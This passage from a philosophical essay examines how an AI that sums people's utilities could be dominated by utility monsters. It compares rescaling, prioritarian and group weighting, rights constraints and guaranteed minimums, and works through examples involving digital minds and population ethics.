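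If Hana stops caring about the nineteen questions, her whole range goes to the last one, and she wins it by 1 to 0.5. She still gets what she used to want on the other nineteen, because ten people continue to want it. Even by her old preferences, she goes from 95% satisfied to 100%. She could get the same result by lying about her preferences. An AI that reads preferences perfectly would prevent that, but it would still have to honour a real change.

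Under a plain sum, a person could gain by learning to feel everything three times as strongly. Rescaling removes that advantage but rewards people for caring about only one question. Narrowing their concerns in this way works best for people whose neighbours already protect their other interests. If all eleven people do it, nobody will care about at least nine of the twenty questions, including some on which nearly everyone used to agree.

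Narrowing doesn't always help. If Hana had cared equally about twenty closely contested questions, narrowing to one would have secured it but given up her influence on the other nineteen. So there is an incentive to narrow, but it is limited, and it seems less dangerous than a contest to feel more, where a person who feels intensely enough wins every question at once.

### Which options go on the list

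A person's best and worst options depend on which options are available. Ana and Ben's holiday preferences already ran from 0 to 1, and the mountains had the highest total. If the options also include a week of camping in a swamp, Ana likes it exactly as little as staying at home, but Ben dislikes it so much that everything else looks good to him by comparison.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
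| Sea | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Mountains | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.65 |
| Home | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Camping | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They now go to the sea, Ben's least favourite of the original three, even though neither of them ever considered camping. Ben's horror of swamps takes up nine tenths of his scale, which leaves only one tenth for his preferences among the other three options. Anyone who can add options to the list can therefore reduce a chosen person's influence by adding one that only that person would hate.

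No other way of rescaling avoids this completely. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any method that never misses a chance to benefit someone without making anyone else worse off, and doesn't simply follow one person's preferences, can give a different result when an irrelevant option is added. Every such method also gives someone a reason to lie in some situation.

Dhillon and Mertens treat this dependence as the source of information about how strongly people prefer one option to another. They quote an argument that if comparisons between people must rest on preferences, we can tell that one person prefers *x* to *y* more strongly than another prefers *y* to *x* only by looking at how both options compare with others. The reply has some force, because strength of preference can't be measured this way without a third option. When the list contains only two options, each person's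 favourite scores 1 and the other scores 0, so the 0-to-1 rule is a majority vote.

Majority voting can produce cycles. If three people rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. MacAskill and colleagues prove that any statistical rule of this type can produce cycles too if the AI rescales each person's utilities separately for every decision. They would therefore rescale once, over all the decisions that could arise.

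#### Letting need show

A wider list of options also answers part of the complaint that rescaling hides differences in need. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* borrows an example from Pearce, in which a planner chooses for five children in a kindergarten. Under the first option, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these are the only options, the extra toy raises the score of each of the four from 0 to 1, just as the cure does for the fifth. The first option then wins by a total of 4 to 1, and the fifth child dies.

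If we add possible worlds in which each of the other children dies, the thousand-and-first toy might raise a healthy child only from 0.999 to 1, whereas the cure takes the fifth child from 0 to almost 1. The sums are then roughly 5 for the cure and 4 for the toys. All five children share the same scale, and the sick child counts for more because that child is at the bottom of it. Much of what we ordinarily call need probably works the same way.

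Dana's illness is another example. If the AI lists only office temperatures from 16 to 28 °C, Dana's worst temperature is eight degrees from her favourite, and her colleagues' worst is eight degrees from theirs. Rescaling then makes a degree count equally for everyone, and the AI picks 20.4 °C. If the list also includes death, poverty and a long happy life, and these matter about as much to Dana as to the others, each degree takes up a hundred times as much of her scale as of theirs. The AI then picks 23.6 °C, which is also the temperature that maximizes the sum of their true utilities.

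But a wide list makes people's influence depend on how far their scales extend. Suppose Ivo's best conceivable life lasts 100 years and Jun's lasts a million, and that each values extra years in proportion to their number. A happy year is worth 0.01 to Ivo and 0.000001 to Jun, so an AI that could give the year to only one of them would count Ivo's interest 10,000 times as heavily. If the list contains only what each person has imagined, people who have imagined a narrower range of outcomes get more influence.

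*Fair Utilitarianism* mentions a looser version of the rule, in which 0 and 1 mark a "bad" and a "good" option that are generally, but not necessarily, the worst and the best. A designer could set 0 at dying today and 1 at living a decent ordinary life. Adding swamps or million-year lives to the list of options would then not change the scale. But utility would no longer be capped at 1, so a being whose utility rose to 1,000 for options better than the decent life would again be a utility monster.

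### Thermostats, bacteria and people

A wide list reveals Dana's need because her colleagues care about many other things and put only a small part of their scales on the temperature. Suppose the difference between 20 and 24 °C takes up a thousandth of each colleague's range and a tenth of Dana's. Now suppose the AI also counts the thermostat as an agent whose only preference is for the room to be at exactly 24 °C. Its entire range falls on that one question, so it would count ten times as much as Dana and outweigh 999 of her colleagues combined.

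Shulman and Bostrom object that a thermostat would count as much as a complex mind, but this may understate the problem. The thermostat can count for far more on the one question it has preferences about, because all its weight falls on that question while a complex mind's weight is spread over many. Thermostats are also much cheaper to produce in large numbers than copies of Dr. Evil.

The obvious answer is not to count thermostats, but many other cases are less clear. One reader of a summary of Daniel Hausman's article *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) objected that under the 0-to-1 rule, taking a bacterium from its worst state to its best would be as good as doing the same for a human. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally, but conceded that humans and other animals would probably count equally.

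A designer could instead give each being a weight, perhaps a millionth for a bacterium, a half for a dog and 1 for a human. This is more plausible than counting them all equally. But if some minds count for less than a human because they are simpler, it is hard to say why a much more complex mind shouldn't count for more. A digital mind with a weight of a million would recreate the problem of Nozick's monster, because of its assigned weight rather than the intensity of its feelings.

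#### Does the rule measure welfare?

Hausman uses the rule's implausible results to argue against the theory that how well someone's life goes depends only on how far their preferences are satisfied. On this theory, two people at the bottom of their rankings both have nothing they want, and it makes no sense to say that one of them has even less. Since two people at the top likewise both have everything they want, the theory makes the 0-to-1 rule the only correct comparison if preferences can be measured on a scale with a top and a bottom, without any appeal to fairness.

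Yet people at the same place in their rankings often don't seem equally well off. Someone with very modest wishes, for example, may have everything they want and still lead a narrow life. Hausman thinks this intuition underlies the objections to the rule from Sen, Peter Hammond, John Rawls and James Griffin. Hausman concludes that the mistake is to equate welfare with satisfied preferences. Weintraub, in a critical note also called *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that Hausman's arguments for the 0-to-1 rule fail. Weintraub adds that requiring a theory of welfare to allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people would undermine other plausible theories too.

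If Hausman is right, a designer can't use the rule to show that intense beings gain no more welfare than we do. Pain makes the problem clearest. Suppose a being's worst state is a hundred times as painful as any human's, and the AI can either take that being from its worst state to its best or do the same for two people. After rescaling, the people's gains add up to 2 and the being's gain is 1, so the AI helps the people, even though helping the being would prevent far more pain.

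MacAskill and colleagues describe a defence that accepts that a utility monster's preferences really are much stronger, but holds that it is still unfair for one individual to have "such an enormous sway over the social ordering". The AI would then rescale everyone's preferences for the sake of fairness, much as an election gives each voter one vote regardless of how much they care about the result. That seems reasonable when people are deciding together what an AI should do. It is harder to accept in a hospital, where the severity of patients' suffering should affect who gets the morphine. Shulman and Bostrom similarly object that equal-say rules ignore the emotional signs we normally use to judge how badly someone wants something.

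#### Those who can walk away

Their remaining objection is that equal weights may not give powerful parties a reason to cooperate. Suppose one of the eleven individuals in the 100-unit example could seize 60 units by refusing to take part. A purely self-interested individual in that position would reject the equal share of 9.09 units, perhaps before the AI was built.

Weighting people by their bargaining power would solve this, and would also keep out utility monsters that have strong feelings but no power. But Shulman and Bostrom find this approach "perilously close to 'might makes right'", and note that it offers no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable whatever the vulnerable can offer in return. The example of the fanatics who wanted others to suffer shows how much a bargain can reward the power to do harm. A defender of equal weights can also say that power matters mainly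 while people are deciding whether to build the AI. Once a sufficiently powerful AI divides the resources, nobody can seize 60 units, and the only reason left to give the strong more would be an earlier promise to them.

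## Giving less weight to the gains of those already well off

Putting everyone on the same scale stops a utility monster by ignoring how much more it gains than others do. Under prioritarianism, the monster does gain more, but its gains get less weight because it is already so well off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines the view as ranking outcomes by applying a concave function to each individual's welfare and then adding up the results. A concave function rises less and less steeply, as Hibbard's *f* does.

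Parfit drew attention to the view in a 1991 lecture, using an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent can move to the suburbs, which would suit a healthy child, or to the city, where a sick child could get treatment. Parfit puts the healthy child's welfare at 25 in the suburbs and 20 in the city, and the sick child's at 9 and 10. The sum favours the suburbs by 34 to 30. A prioritarian can choose the city, because the sick child's gain of one unit comes at a much lower level of welfare than the healthy child's loss of five. Parfit stresses that this priority does not depend on comparing the children, just as people at high altitudes would find it no easier to breathe if nobody lived below them.

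Whether a prioritarian chooses the city depends on the function. *Utils and Shmutils* (Nebel 2021) describes the family of functions that many theorists use. Someone with welfare *w* contributes *w*^(1−γ)/(1−γ) to the total, or log *w* if γ is 1, so an extra unit for that person has a weight of *w*^(−γ). If γ is 0, the total is the plain sum of welfare. If γ is 1, doubling someone's welfare halves the weight of their next unit, and if γ is 2, it cuts the weight to a quarter. In Nagel's example, a prioritarian chooses the city only if γ is about 1.9 or more, so even this modest sacrifice of total welfare requires weights that fall steeply as welfare rises.

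### How much the monster gets

Suppose a human and a being that is *k* times as efficient share a fixed amount of some resource. The human gets a welfare of *h* from *h* units, and the being gets *km* from *m* units. The weighted total is highest when the next bit of resource would add the same amount in either place. It would give the human one unit of welfare per unit of resource, at a weight of *h*^(−γ), and the being *k* units of welfare, at a weight of (*km*)^(−γ). Setting *h*^(−γ) equal to *k* × (*km*)^(−γ) and rearranging gives

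*m*/*h* = *k*^((1−γ)/γ).

The table shows the results for a being 1,000 times as efficient as the human. The last column replaces it with 1,000 such beings.

| γ | One being's share | Its welfare compared with the human's | Combined share of 1,000 beings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | The human has none | 100% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 1,000,000 times | 99.9999% |
| 1 | 50% | 1,000 times | 99.9% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 32 times | 96.9% |
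| 3 | 1.0% | 10 times | 90.9% |

Giving less weight to the well off therefore stops a single monster only if the weight falls fast enough. The square root, a common example of a prioritarian function, corresponds to γ = 0.5 and still gives the being 99.9% of the resource. At γ = 1, the being's efficiency doesn't affect its share, because log(*km*) = log *k* + log *m*, and log *k* is the same however the resource is divided. Above 1, greater efficiency reduces the being's share, since it needs very little to be well off. Even with 3.1% of the resource, it has 32 times the human's welfare.

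Weaker weights are enough to limit a being's share when its returns also diminish. In the 100-unit example, the being with utility 10√*x* got 90.9 units under a plain sum. With γ at 0.5, it gets 31.7 and each of the ten people gets 6.8. With γ at 1, all eleven get the same number of units, while the share of the being with utility 10*x* falls from 99.975 units under a plain sum to 16.7.

A γ of 1 offers less protection when the gain doesn't come from dividing a fixed resource. In *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024) ask how much Ana could lose for the sake of a limitless gain to Ben if the two start with equal incomes. If γ is 1 or less, she could lose everything. With the logarithm (γ = 1), a ten-thousandfold rise for Ben makes up for cutting Ana's income to a ten-thousandth of what it was. If γ is above 1, Ana always keeps at least 2^(1/(1−γ)) of her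 starting income, which is half at γ = 2 and about 71% at γ = 3. The same mathematics applies to welfare if we can measure and compare it.

Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite surveys in which people's answers imply values around 3, averaging 2.9 among students and 3.27 in Ontario. A value of 3 seems high enough to stop a utility monster if it applies to welfare, but the surveys asked about income, and people may favour equal incomes partly because money has diminishing marginal utility. If utility is the square root of income, a value of 3 for income corresponds to a γ of 5 for welfare. But if the marginal utility of money is inversely proportional to the cube of income, a plain sum of utilities would produce the same answers, and γ could be 0.

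### Many beings instead of one

The share formula applies to each being separately, so *n* equally efficient beings each get *k*^((1−γ)/γ) times as much as the human, and together they get *n* times that. At γ = 2, if one such being would get 3.1% when sharing only with the human, a group of 1,000 would together get nearly everything. Copies of an ordinary person have a *k* of 1, so each gets as much as the human, whatever γ is.

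Ana's guarantee also shrinks as more people gain. Fleurbaey and Zambrano show that when two people gain, she keeps at least 3^(1/(1−γ)) of her starting level. By the same reasoning, if a trillion people gained, she would be guaranteed only a millionth of it at γ = 3. Prioritarian weighting therefore needs a separate rule for counting copies to stop Dr. Evil.

Ghatanathoah ran into this problem with a related proposal, which treats total utility and equality as two values with diminishing returns relative to each other. Under this proposal, it is always better for the monster to share, however efficient it is. A commenter asked what would happen if the monster's brain consisted of 10^40 separate processes, each as intelligent as a human. Equality would then also favour feeding humanity to it. Ghatanathoah replied that this would be a crowd of people piloting a giant robot, not a utility monster,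 and that it would still be wrong to kill someone to create a new person. Another commenter pointed out that a crowd of pilots could gradually merge into one mind.

The table shows how much an AI's allocation depends on where along those steps it sets the boundary between one mind and several. Suppose a computer system runs 1,000 processes and is 1,000 times as efficient as a human at turning the resource into welfare. At γ = 2, an AI that counts the system as one mind gives it 3.1% of the resource, while an AI that counts each process separately gives it 96.9%, even though the system's total welfare from any given amount is the same either way.

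Prioritarian weighting can make population size matter more than it does in a plain sum. Suppose Parfit's population A has ten billion people with welfare 100, and everyone in Z has welfare 1. Under a plain sum, Z is better only if it has more than a trillion people. Under a square-root weighting, it needs only 100 billion and one, so Z can be better with just over a tenth of A's total welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Super-repugnant Conclusion.

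### Replacing humanity one person at a time

In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) argues that prioritarianism fails to rule out replacing humans with digital minds once we can choose who will exist. Suppose the resources for one happy human life could instead support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's welfare. Start with a future containing 100 happy humans, and replace one of them with ten of these beings. If that makes the future better, replacing a second human should make it better again, and so on. After 100 steps, there are 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans. If each step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, this is the best future in the series.

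Avoiding this conclusion requires denying that at least one replacement is an improvement, and most theories that rank outcomes only by welfare can't do that. Total and average welfare both rise at every step. With square-root weights, a human with a welfare of 1 contributes 1 and the ten replacements contribute 100. Even ignoring welfare above the highest human level doesn't help, because ten beings at that cap still add up to more than one human at or below it.

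The square root gives every happy life a positive score, but for γ above 1 the formula *w*^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is always negative. An AI that added up these scores would prefer an empty world to any number of wonderful lives. Prioritarians can avoid this by subtracting from each score the score of a life at some modest level, so that lives above that level count as positive. Hong's replacement is then an improvement for every γ, as long as the new lives are above that level. So even a steep function that leaves the human 97% of a shared resource can favour a future without humans.

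Some philosophers hold that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. On this view, replacing humanity with super-beneficiaries isn't better, because the super-beneficiaries wouldn't otherwise have existed and the humans gain nothing. But on the version Hong considers, futures with different people can't be ranked at all, so replacing humanity isn't worse either, and Hong wants a theory on which it is.

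### Weighting groups

Hong's remedy is to apply the concave function to the total welfare of each *group* and then add the results. Hong supports this with cases in which people seem to care about groups. In one, a nature reserve would give 100 polar bears 5 units of welfare a year each, while a shopping mall on the same land would give 1,000 humans 1 unit each and wipe out the bears. The mall would produce twice as much welfare, but many people would choose the reserve.

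If there are two groups, humans and super-beneficiaries, and the second is 1,000 times as efficient, the square root gives humanity about 0.1% of the resources and the logarithm gives it half. These are the same shares as for one human and one being, because each group now counts once. Making more super-beneficiaries, including by copying them, no longer increases their group's share. At some point, replacing another human with a super-beneficiary also makes things worse, because the loss to the small human total outweighs the gain to the super-beneficiaries' much larger total.

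#### Which groups count

The result depends on how we divide individuals into groups. Putting everyone in one group gives a plain sum, and treating each individual as a group gives ordinary prioritarianism. Hong suggests that the relevant groups are those that help explain large differences in welfare, which would separate humans from super-beneficiaries. Someone could still define a group as everyone with exactly Bob's level of welfare. Hong replies that we should test proposed groups against our judgments about particular distributions, and nobody thinks Bob deserves priority because he is the only member of his group.

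That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but an AI's designers would still have to supply the list of groups, and developers would have a reason to lengthen it. With the logarithm, every group gets the same share. If super-beneficiaries formed nine distinct families, each counted as a group, humanity would get 10%, and with 99 families it would get 1%. Hong says we couldn't really make every new super-beneficiary its own group, since society would have to treat each one completely differently, but a few dozen families seem much easier to create.

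Splitting a population into groups can also raise the score even when total welfare falls. Suppose a population has a total welfare of 1,000, and someone slightly oppresses its bald members, creating two groups with totals of 500 and 499. The square root of 1,000 is 31.6, but the square roots of 500 and 499 add up to 44.7. To avoid calling this an improvement, Hong holds that worlds containing different groups can't be compared. But then creating a group through oppression doesn't make the world worse either. The principle also implies that we have no reason to create super-beneficiaries, but that once they exist, letting humanity die out would be worse than keeping both groups.

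#### The Few and the Masses

In Hong's most worrying case, a handful of royals (the Few) are extremely happy, while an astronomical number of people (the Masses) have lives barely worth living. A rare resource can either double the welfare of everyone in the Masses or add one royal with a merely okay life. If the function is concave enough and the Masses are numerous enough, adding the royal counts as better, because the Masses have the larger total welfare and are therefore treated as the better-off group.

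Suppose the Few have a total welfare of 1,000, the new royal would add 50, and the Masses have 10 billion. With the logarithm, doubling the Masses' welfare adds 0.69 and the new royal adds 0.05. Hong's two worked examples, the square root and the logarithm, both give the right answer here. But with γ at 2, the royal's life adds nearly a million times as much as doubling the Masses' welfare. A designer who wanted humanity to get more than half in the two-group case would need a γ above 1, and would then neglect the Masses whenever there were enough of them.

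Hong considers a measure of group welfare in which additional members matter less as the group grows and the average matters more. The other response is to accept the verdict, since insects are the Masses compared with us. Hong thinks humanity is in an awkward position, because a theory that favours the happiest groups would give everything to super-beneficiaries, and one that favours the least happy would give everything to insects.

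### Beings that are too badly off

An individual who is very badly off can also take priority over the rest of us. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell changes Nozick's example so that the monster starts out in terrible suffering. In *Num Nums* (2021), a summary of the paper, Chappell argues that giving such a being significant relief plausibly should outweigh smaller harms or benefits to others. If so, people may be troubled by Nozick's monster because it is already well off, not because one individual outweighs many. Chappell concludes that the original case isn't a damning objection to utilitarianism.

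A prioritarian AI would be generous to the worst off, possibly far too generous. If a being is only a thousandth as efficient as a human, a plain sum gives it nothing, the logarithm gives it half of the shared resource, and γ = 2 gives it 96.9%. That is the human's share in the earlier example, with the roles reversed. The same steepness that keeps an efficient monster's share small gives nearly everything to an inefficient one. One commenter on Ghatanathoah's post calls such a being a "disutility monster" and gives the example of severely ill people, who need thousands of dollars for things that others get almost for free.

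Many people would want seriously ill patients to get more than healthy people, which the logarithm doesn't provide. But giving priority to the worse off causes trouble when help makes almost no difference to them. *The Ethics of Distribution* imagines Jane, whose life is so miserable that it is worth not living, and someone else who is just as miserable at each moment but lives far longer. Such a life could be any length, so there is no limit to how much worse off than Jane someone could be. The dissertation calls these beings Priority Monsters and argues that prioritarian and egalitarian principles can't plausibly avoid requiring us to spare one of them a mild headache instead of sparing Jane many years of misery. A plain sum avoids this problem because it compares only the sizes of the benefits.

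The weights produce similar results even when every life is worth living. Suppose someone has a welfare of 0.01 and γ is 2. Raising that person's welfare to 0.011 changes their contribution to the total score from −100 to −90.9, a gain of about 9.1. Raising an ordinary person's welfare from 1 to any higher level adds less than 1. The AI would therefore choose to give the first person a thousandth of a unit over giving nine ordinary people gains of any size.

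### Where the zero lies

Jane's life falls below zero, where the usual formula doesn't work. Moving the zero can also change how a prioritarian sum ranks outcomes for a fixed group, though it never changes how a plain sum ranks them. Suppose two people could have welfare levels of 4 and 4, or of 2 and 9. If we add the logarithms of their welfare, the unequal option is better, since 2 × 9 is more than 4 × 4. But if the zero should have been one unit higher, the levels are really 3 and 3, or 1 and 8, and the equal option is better. *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* (Adler and Treich 2015) therefore includes the choice of a scale with a meaningful zero among the normative choices that the standard version requires.

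The obvious choice for zero is a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living. But as Nebel points out, the formula then fails for lives worse than that. Negative numbers have no real logarithm. With γ at 3, someone at −1 scores −0.5 and someone at −2 scores −0.125, so an AI would raise its total by making a tormented person's life worse. We can never be sure that nobody in a large society has such a life.

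One could move the zero down to the worst welfare level that anyone has in any available option, but then irrelevant options matter again. In one of Nebel's examples, Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can either give each of them 1 unit or give Bob alone 3 units. If their current level is zero and γ is 0.5, helping both is better. Now add the option of making both of them 100 units worse off. Nobody would choose it, but it lowers the zero by 100 units, so helping both now puts them at 101 each, while helping Bob alone puts Ann at 100 and Bob at 103. Helping Bob alone is now better.

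Nebel concludes that we have to reject this family of functions. The family is attractive because changing the unit of welfare never changes the ranking, but Nebel shows that no prioritarian function can keep this property while covering both good and bad lives. Nebel instead applies the function to amounts with units, such as 2 utils rather than the number 2. Anyone who changed the unit would then convert the function too, as one converts a speed limit from miles to kilometres. This allows functions that work for welfare below zero, but a designer would have to decide which levels of welfare are special, and the simple share formula would no longer hold in general.

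### What people would choose in advance

The remaining problem arises when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose Anandi is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment and must be treated before anyone knows which. Treatment for the severe impairment would leave her welfare at 4 if she develops that one and 7 if she develops the slight one. Treatment for the slight impairment would leave it at 2 or 10, respectively. Her expected welfare is 5.5 with the first treatment and 6 with the second. But a prioritarian AI that averages the square roots of her possible welfare levels scores the first treatment at 2.32 and the second at 2.29, so it picks the one that is worse for her in expectation, even though nobody else is affected. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve use this example against prioritarianism.

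Some prioritarians answer that the weights should apply only when people's interests conflict. That settles Anandi's case, but the problem remains in some cases with two people. Suppose a coin toss would give either Carlie or Dave a welfare of 80 and the other 20, so each has an expected welfare of 50. With square-root weights, the AI would instead give each of them 46 for certain, even though the toss has a higher expected welfare for both. As with a capped total, Harsanyi's theorem implies that the AI will sometimes choose an option that is worse for everyone in expectation.

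Eleven people with a welfare of 10 each might also want a lottery that turns one of them into a utility monster. If the winner gets 100,000 and the others fall to 1, everyone's expected welfare rises from 10 to about 9,092. At γ = 2, the total score falls from −1.1 to about −10, so the AI forbids the lottery.

The AI could avoid overruling people by applying the weights to each person's *expected* welfare. It would then allow the lottery. But it would also be indifferent between giving Carlie and Dave 50 each and tossing the coin for them, even though it would prefer the equal division to either result of the toss.

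A more promising reply is that people needn't want to maximize their own expected welfare. It is not obviously irrational to turn down a ticket for the monster lottery for fear of ending up at 1. If everyone's caution about their own welfare matches the prioritarian function, the AI no longer overrules anyone. Adler and Holtug (2025), in *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, explain that under this assumption the premises of Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism support prioritarianism instead. An AI that added up people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities on a suitable common scale would then give less weight to the gains of the well off. But people's attitudes to risk would determine γ, so designers could no longer choose it to keep monsters out. If those attitudes matched only the square root function, a being 1,000 times as efficient as a human would still get 99.9% of what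 the two of them shared.

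## Accepting the verdict, limiting the sum, or dividing resources

Bounds, common scales and priority weights all change the numbers that an AI adds up. One could instead keep those numbers unchanged and accept that a utility monster should get nearly everything. Less drastically, one could make some decisions without using the sum, refuse to create utility monsters, or agree on a division of resources before any such beings exist.

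### Whether we imagine the right monster

The case for accepting the verdict starts from doubts about the intuition against it. Parfit thought we cannot imagine a life a million times as good as ours, and Chappell suggests that people who try instead picture a creature whose welfare has a fairly modest ceiling. They rightly judge, as a utilitarian would, that it would be terrible to sacrifice everyone to make this creature slightly happier, but they mistakenly apply that judgment to the being Nozick described.

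Rosenqvist (2020), in *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*, calls this "misimagining" a case. Readers of a short description fill in details that seem natural, and these can replace something the author has told them to assume. Every creature we know gets less pleasure from each additional unit of a resource and can feel only so much pleasure, so we tend to imagine the monster with both limits even after reading that it has neither.

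Rosenqvist therefore replaces intensity with duration. Tim can give 1,000 people ten seconds of strong pleasure each, or give one person 11,000 seconds of equally strong pleasure. Rosenqvist weakly favours the second option, which produces 10% more pleasure, but expects some readers to prefer sharing.

Little is at stake here, since hardly anyone minds missing ten seconds of pleasure. If we change the seconds to years, the choice is between 1,000 people each living ten more good years and one person living 11,000 more. Many of us would still choose the thousand, even though every moment of the long life is easy to imagine. A utilitarian could reply that the long life isn't worth that much. Chappell points out that it seems irrational to give up fifty more good years for a 50% chance of a hundred more and a 50% chance of instant death, perhaps because people can finish the projects that matter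 most to them in a normal lifespan. But a utilitarian who replies this way is denying that the long-lived person is a utility monster, which gives us no reason to accept the verdict about a being that really is one.

Chappell's suffering monster avoids this problem, because the badness of suffering has no plausible ceiling. If resources that nobody yet owns could spare either a human a week of mild suffering or this being a year of torture, giving them to the being seems right. Chappell then considers resources that people already have, in a case where humanity could either enjoy its last few years before certain extinction or end early to relieve the being's agony. Chappell finds the utilitarian verdict less obvious here but still defensible, and suggests that our reluctance may be a bias in favour of whoever holds the resources now. Someone who believes in a right not to be killed will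 say that the two cases differ morally. The example is therefore most persuasive about unowned resources, which could include much of what a powerful AI would have to divide.

*The Separateness of Persons Objection* gives a more general reason to doubt our intuitions, which barely respond to whether a number is a million or a billion. But someone who can't grasp the size of the monster's gain also can't grasp what eight billion people lose. This insensitivity therefore weakens the evidence against the verdict without providing any evidence for it.

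The same article presents Parfit's argument for adding up small benefits. In a community of just over a million people, we can give one person an extra year of life or give everyone else an extra minute. If we face this choice once for each member, always choosing the year gives everybody one more year, while always choosing the minutes gives everybody about two, so refusing to add up the minutes leaves everyone worse off. This argument doesn't support favoring the monster, because it relies on people taking turns. The monster gains every time at the others' expense, so repeating the choice makes them still worse off.

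### Humans as the monster

Nozick and Russell both noticed that humans may be utility monsters in relation to animals. In *Humans are utility monsters*, Phil Goetz uses this to challenge people who find the monster repugnant. He imagines a monster that gains more than others because its brain makes finer distinctions and forms more abstract ideas, and we do everything for it at the expense of a million simpler beings. Multiplying both numbers by nine billion gives roughly our own situation, even if ants are the only other animals we count. When a society plans a dam, nobody adds up the losses of the squirrels in the valley. People defend such choices by saying that humans are far more intelligent and emotionally complex, which is how Goetz described the monster.

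Goetz thinks people who hold this view should worry about the opposite problem, that a sum might favour the animals. He guesses there may be 10^20 animals, including nematodes, or about 11 billion for each of nine billion people. If each animal's interests counted for a ten-billionth of a person's, the animals' interests together would outweigh humanity's.

As Nozick says of his own examples, finding that two beliefs are inconsistent doesn't settle which one to give up. He imagines someone who enjoys swinging a baseball bat, but can only do it where a cow's head is in the way. A meat-eater who finds no relevant difference between this pleasure and that of eating meat could stop eating meat or conclude that the swing is fine. Nozick thinks the extra pleasure Americans get from eating animals doesn't justify eating them. Tavera Villegas, in *La ley Conan*, starts from Nozick's remarks and argues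 that animals can have meaningful lives, and so can have rights. If so, our treatment of animals is a poor model for how anyone should treat us.

Our behaviour also isn't much evidence that we accept summing welfare. Planners who ignore squirrels when they build a dam never weigh the squirrels' losses against the dam's benefits. An AI that counted every animal's welfare might well give humans fewer resources than we now take.

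One of Goetz's readers asked why the monster's enormous utility should matter to anyone else. Others replied that people who cared about it that much would want to make the sacrifice, just as many would save their mother over several strangers without thinking her a monster. This seems right about personal preferences, but it doesn't help with an AI that sums utility, because its designers have already decided that everyone's utility counts equally.

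### A monster made on purpose

Doubts about whether we can imagine a utility monster matter less if engineers build one. If they could inspect its inner states, as Barta suggests, the evidence for its welfare would come from measurement. Its feelings could also be ones we can imagine. Someone who objects to letting eight people die to keep the fast digital mind running may be imagining the case accurately, since the mind's years are much like ours.

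Accepting the verdict would also reward whoever builds such minds. If an AI sent most of a country's electricity to a certain kind of mind, the companies selling those minds would have a reason to make more of them. People could reasonably object to that even if they were sure the minds were happy.

But the mind has done nothing wrong. Nozick imagines a couple who have an extra child to eat it at age three, and argues that an existing person has claims even against creators who intended to violate those claims. A mind built to capture resources presumably has claims too, whatever its makers wanted, so their motives are a reason to regulate them but not a reason to ignore the mind's welfare.

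Deliberate design also makes errors more likely to matter. Suppose engineers propose 1,000 designs, none of which would gain more than a person does, and the AI has an independent 1% chance of overestimating each design's gain by a factor of 100. The chance that at least one design looks like a utility monster is then 99.996%, and an AI looking for the highest total would build it. Another of Goetz's readers made a similar point about strong conclusions in general, saying that a mistake in the calculation makes us very effective at doing harm. We may resist the monster partly because we are sensibly suspicious of anyone who claims to have found one.

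### Rights and guaranteed minimums

Nozick's own answer is to treat rights as side constraints on the pursuit of a larger total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his view, you may not kill an innocent person even if that is the only way to stop someone else from killing three. A designer could build this in by having the AI discard every option that violates a right, then choose the remaining option with the highest sum. Subtracting a large amount from the sum for each violation would work differently. If each killing subtracted 1,000 units, the AI would kill someone for a gain of 1,001, and would kill one person to prevent two other killings.

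Nozick left open whether rights still hold when respecting them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror". An AI that respects rights except in such cases might decide that the endless agony of Chappell's monster is one of them.

Barta objects that a constraint against sacrifice would let someone leave a girl to drown in a shallow pond to avoid getting wet. Nozick's rights allow this because they forbid harming people but don't require helping them. A designer could add a duty of easy rescue, but it would need a limit, since a being with endless needs could otherwise claim everything through a series of small rescues.

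These rights may not protect humans much either, because they include no claim to help. Nozick's minimal state collects no taxes and provides no welfare payments. Shulman and Bostrom note that if people keep making digital minds until the minds' wages barely cover their costs, wages could fall below what a human needs to live. A human who owned nothing could then starve without anyone violating their rights.

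Most societies provide public aid, and Shulman and Bostrom argue that ordinary principles of equal treatment are enough to cause problems for humans in those societies. A trillion copies of a digital mind could shrink an equal basic income below what a human needs. Payments aimed at equal benefits would be worse for us, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. Unless copies had to share a vote, a digital majority could also rewrite the tax system and property law.

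Guaranteeing everyone enough money to survive would work for a while. Suppose 8 billion people need $10,000 a year each, and a digital mind needs 1/120 as much, as in Shulman and Bostrom's energy example. Adding a trillion digital minds would raise the annual cost from $80 trillion to about $163 trillion, which a richer world could perhaps afford. Adding ten trillion would raise it to about $913 trillion, so the guarantee also requires some limit on how fast minds reproduce.

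A guaranteed minimum can reduce total utility fairly little if the monster's returns diminish. Suppose each of the ten people in the 100-unit example is guaranteed 5 units. The being with utility 10√x then gets 50 units instead of 90.9, and total utility is 93.1, only 11% below the maximum of 104.9. Each person's utility rises from 0.95 to 2.2. If the being's utility is 10x, however, the same guarantee cuts the total from 1,000 to 522.

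One could also reserve some aid for humans. States already give more to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners, and perhaps a species may favour its own members too. Shulman and Bostrom urge caution, because people have used similar arguments to justify racial oppression and the abuse of animals. Basing the preference on social ties wouldn't reliably favour humans, since someone may be much closer to an AI assistant than to a stranger abroad.

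### Refusing to create them

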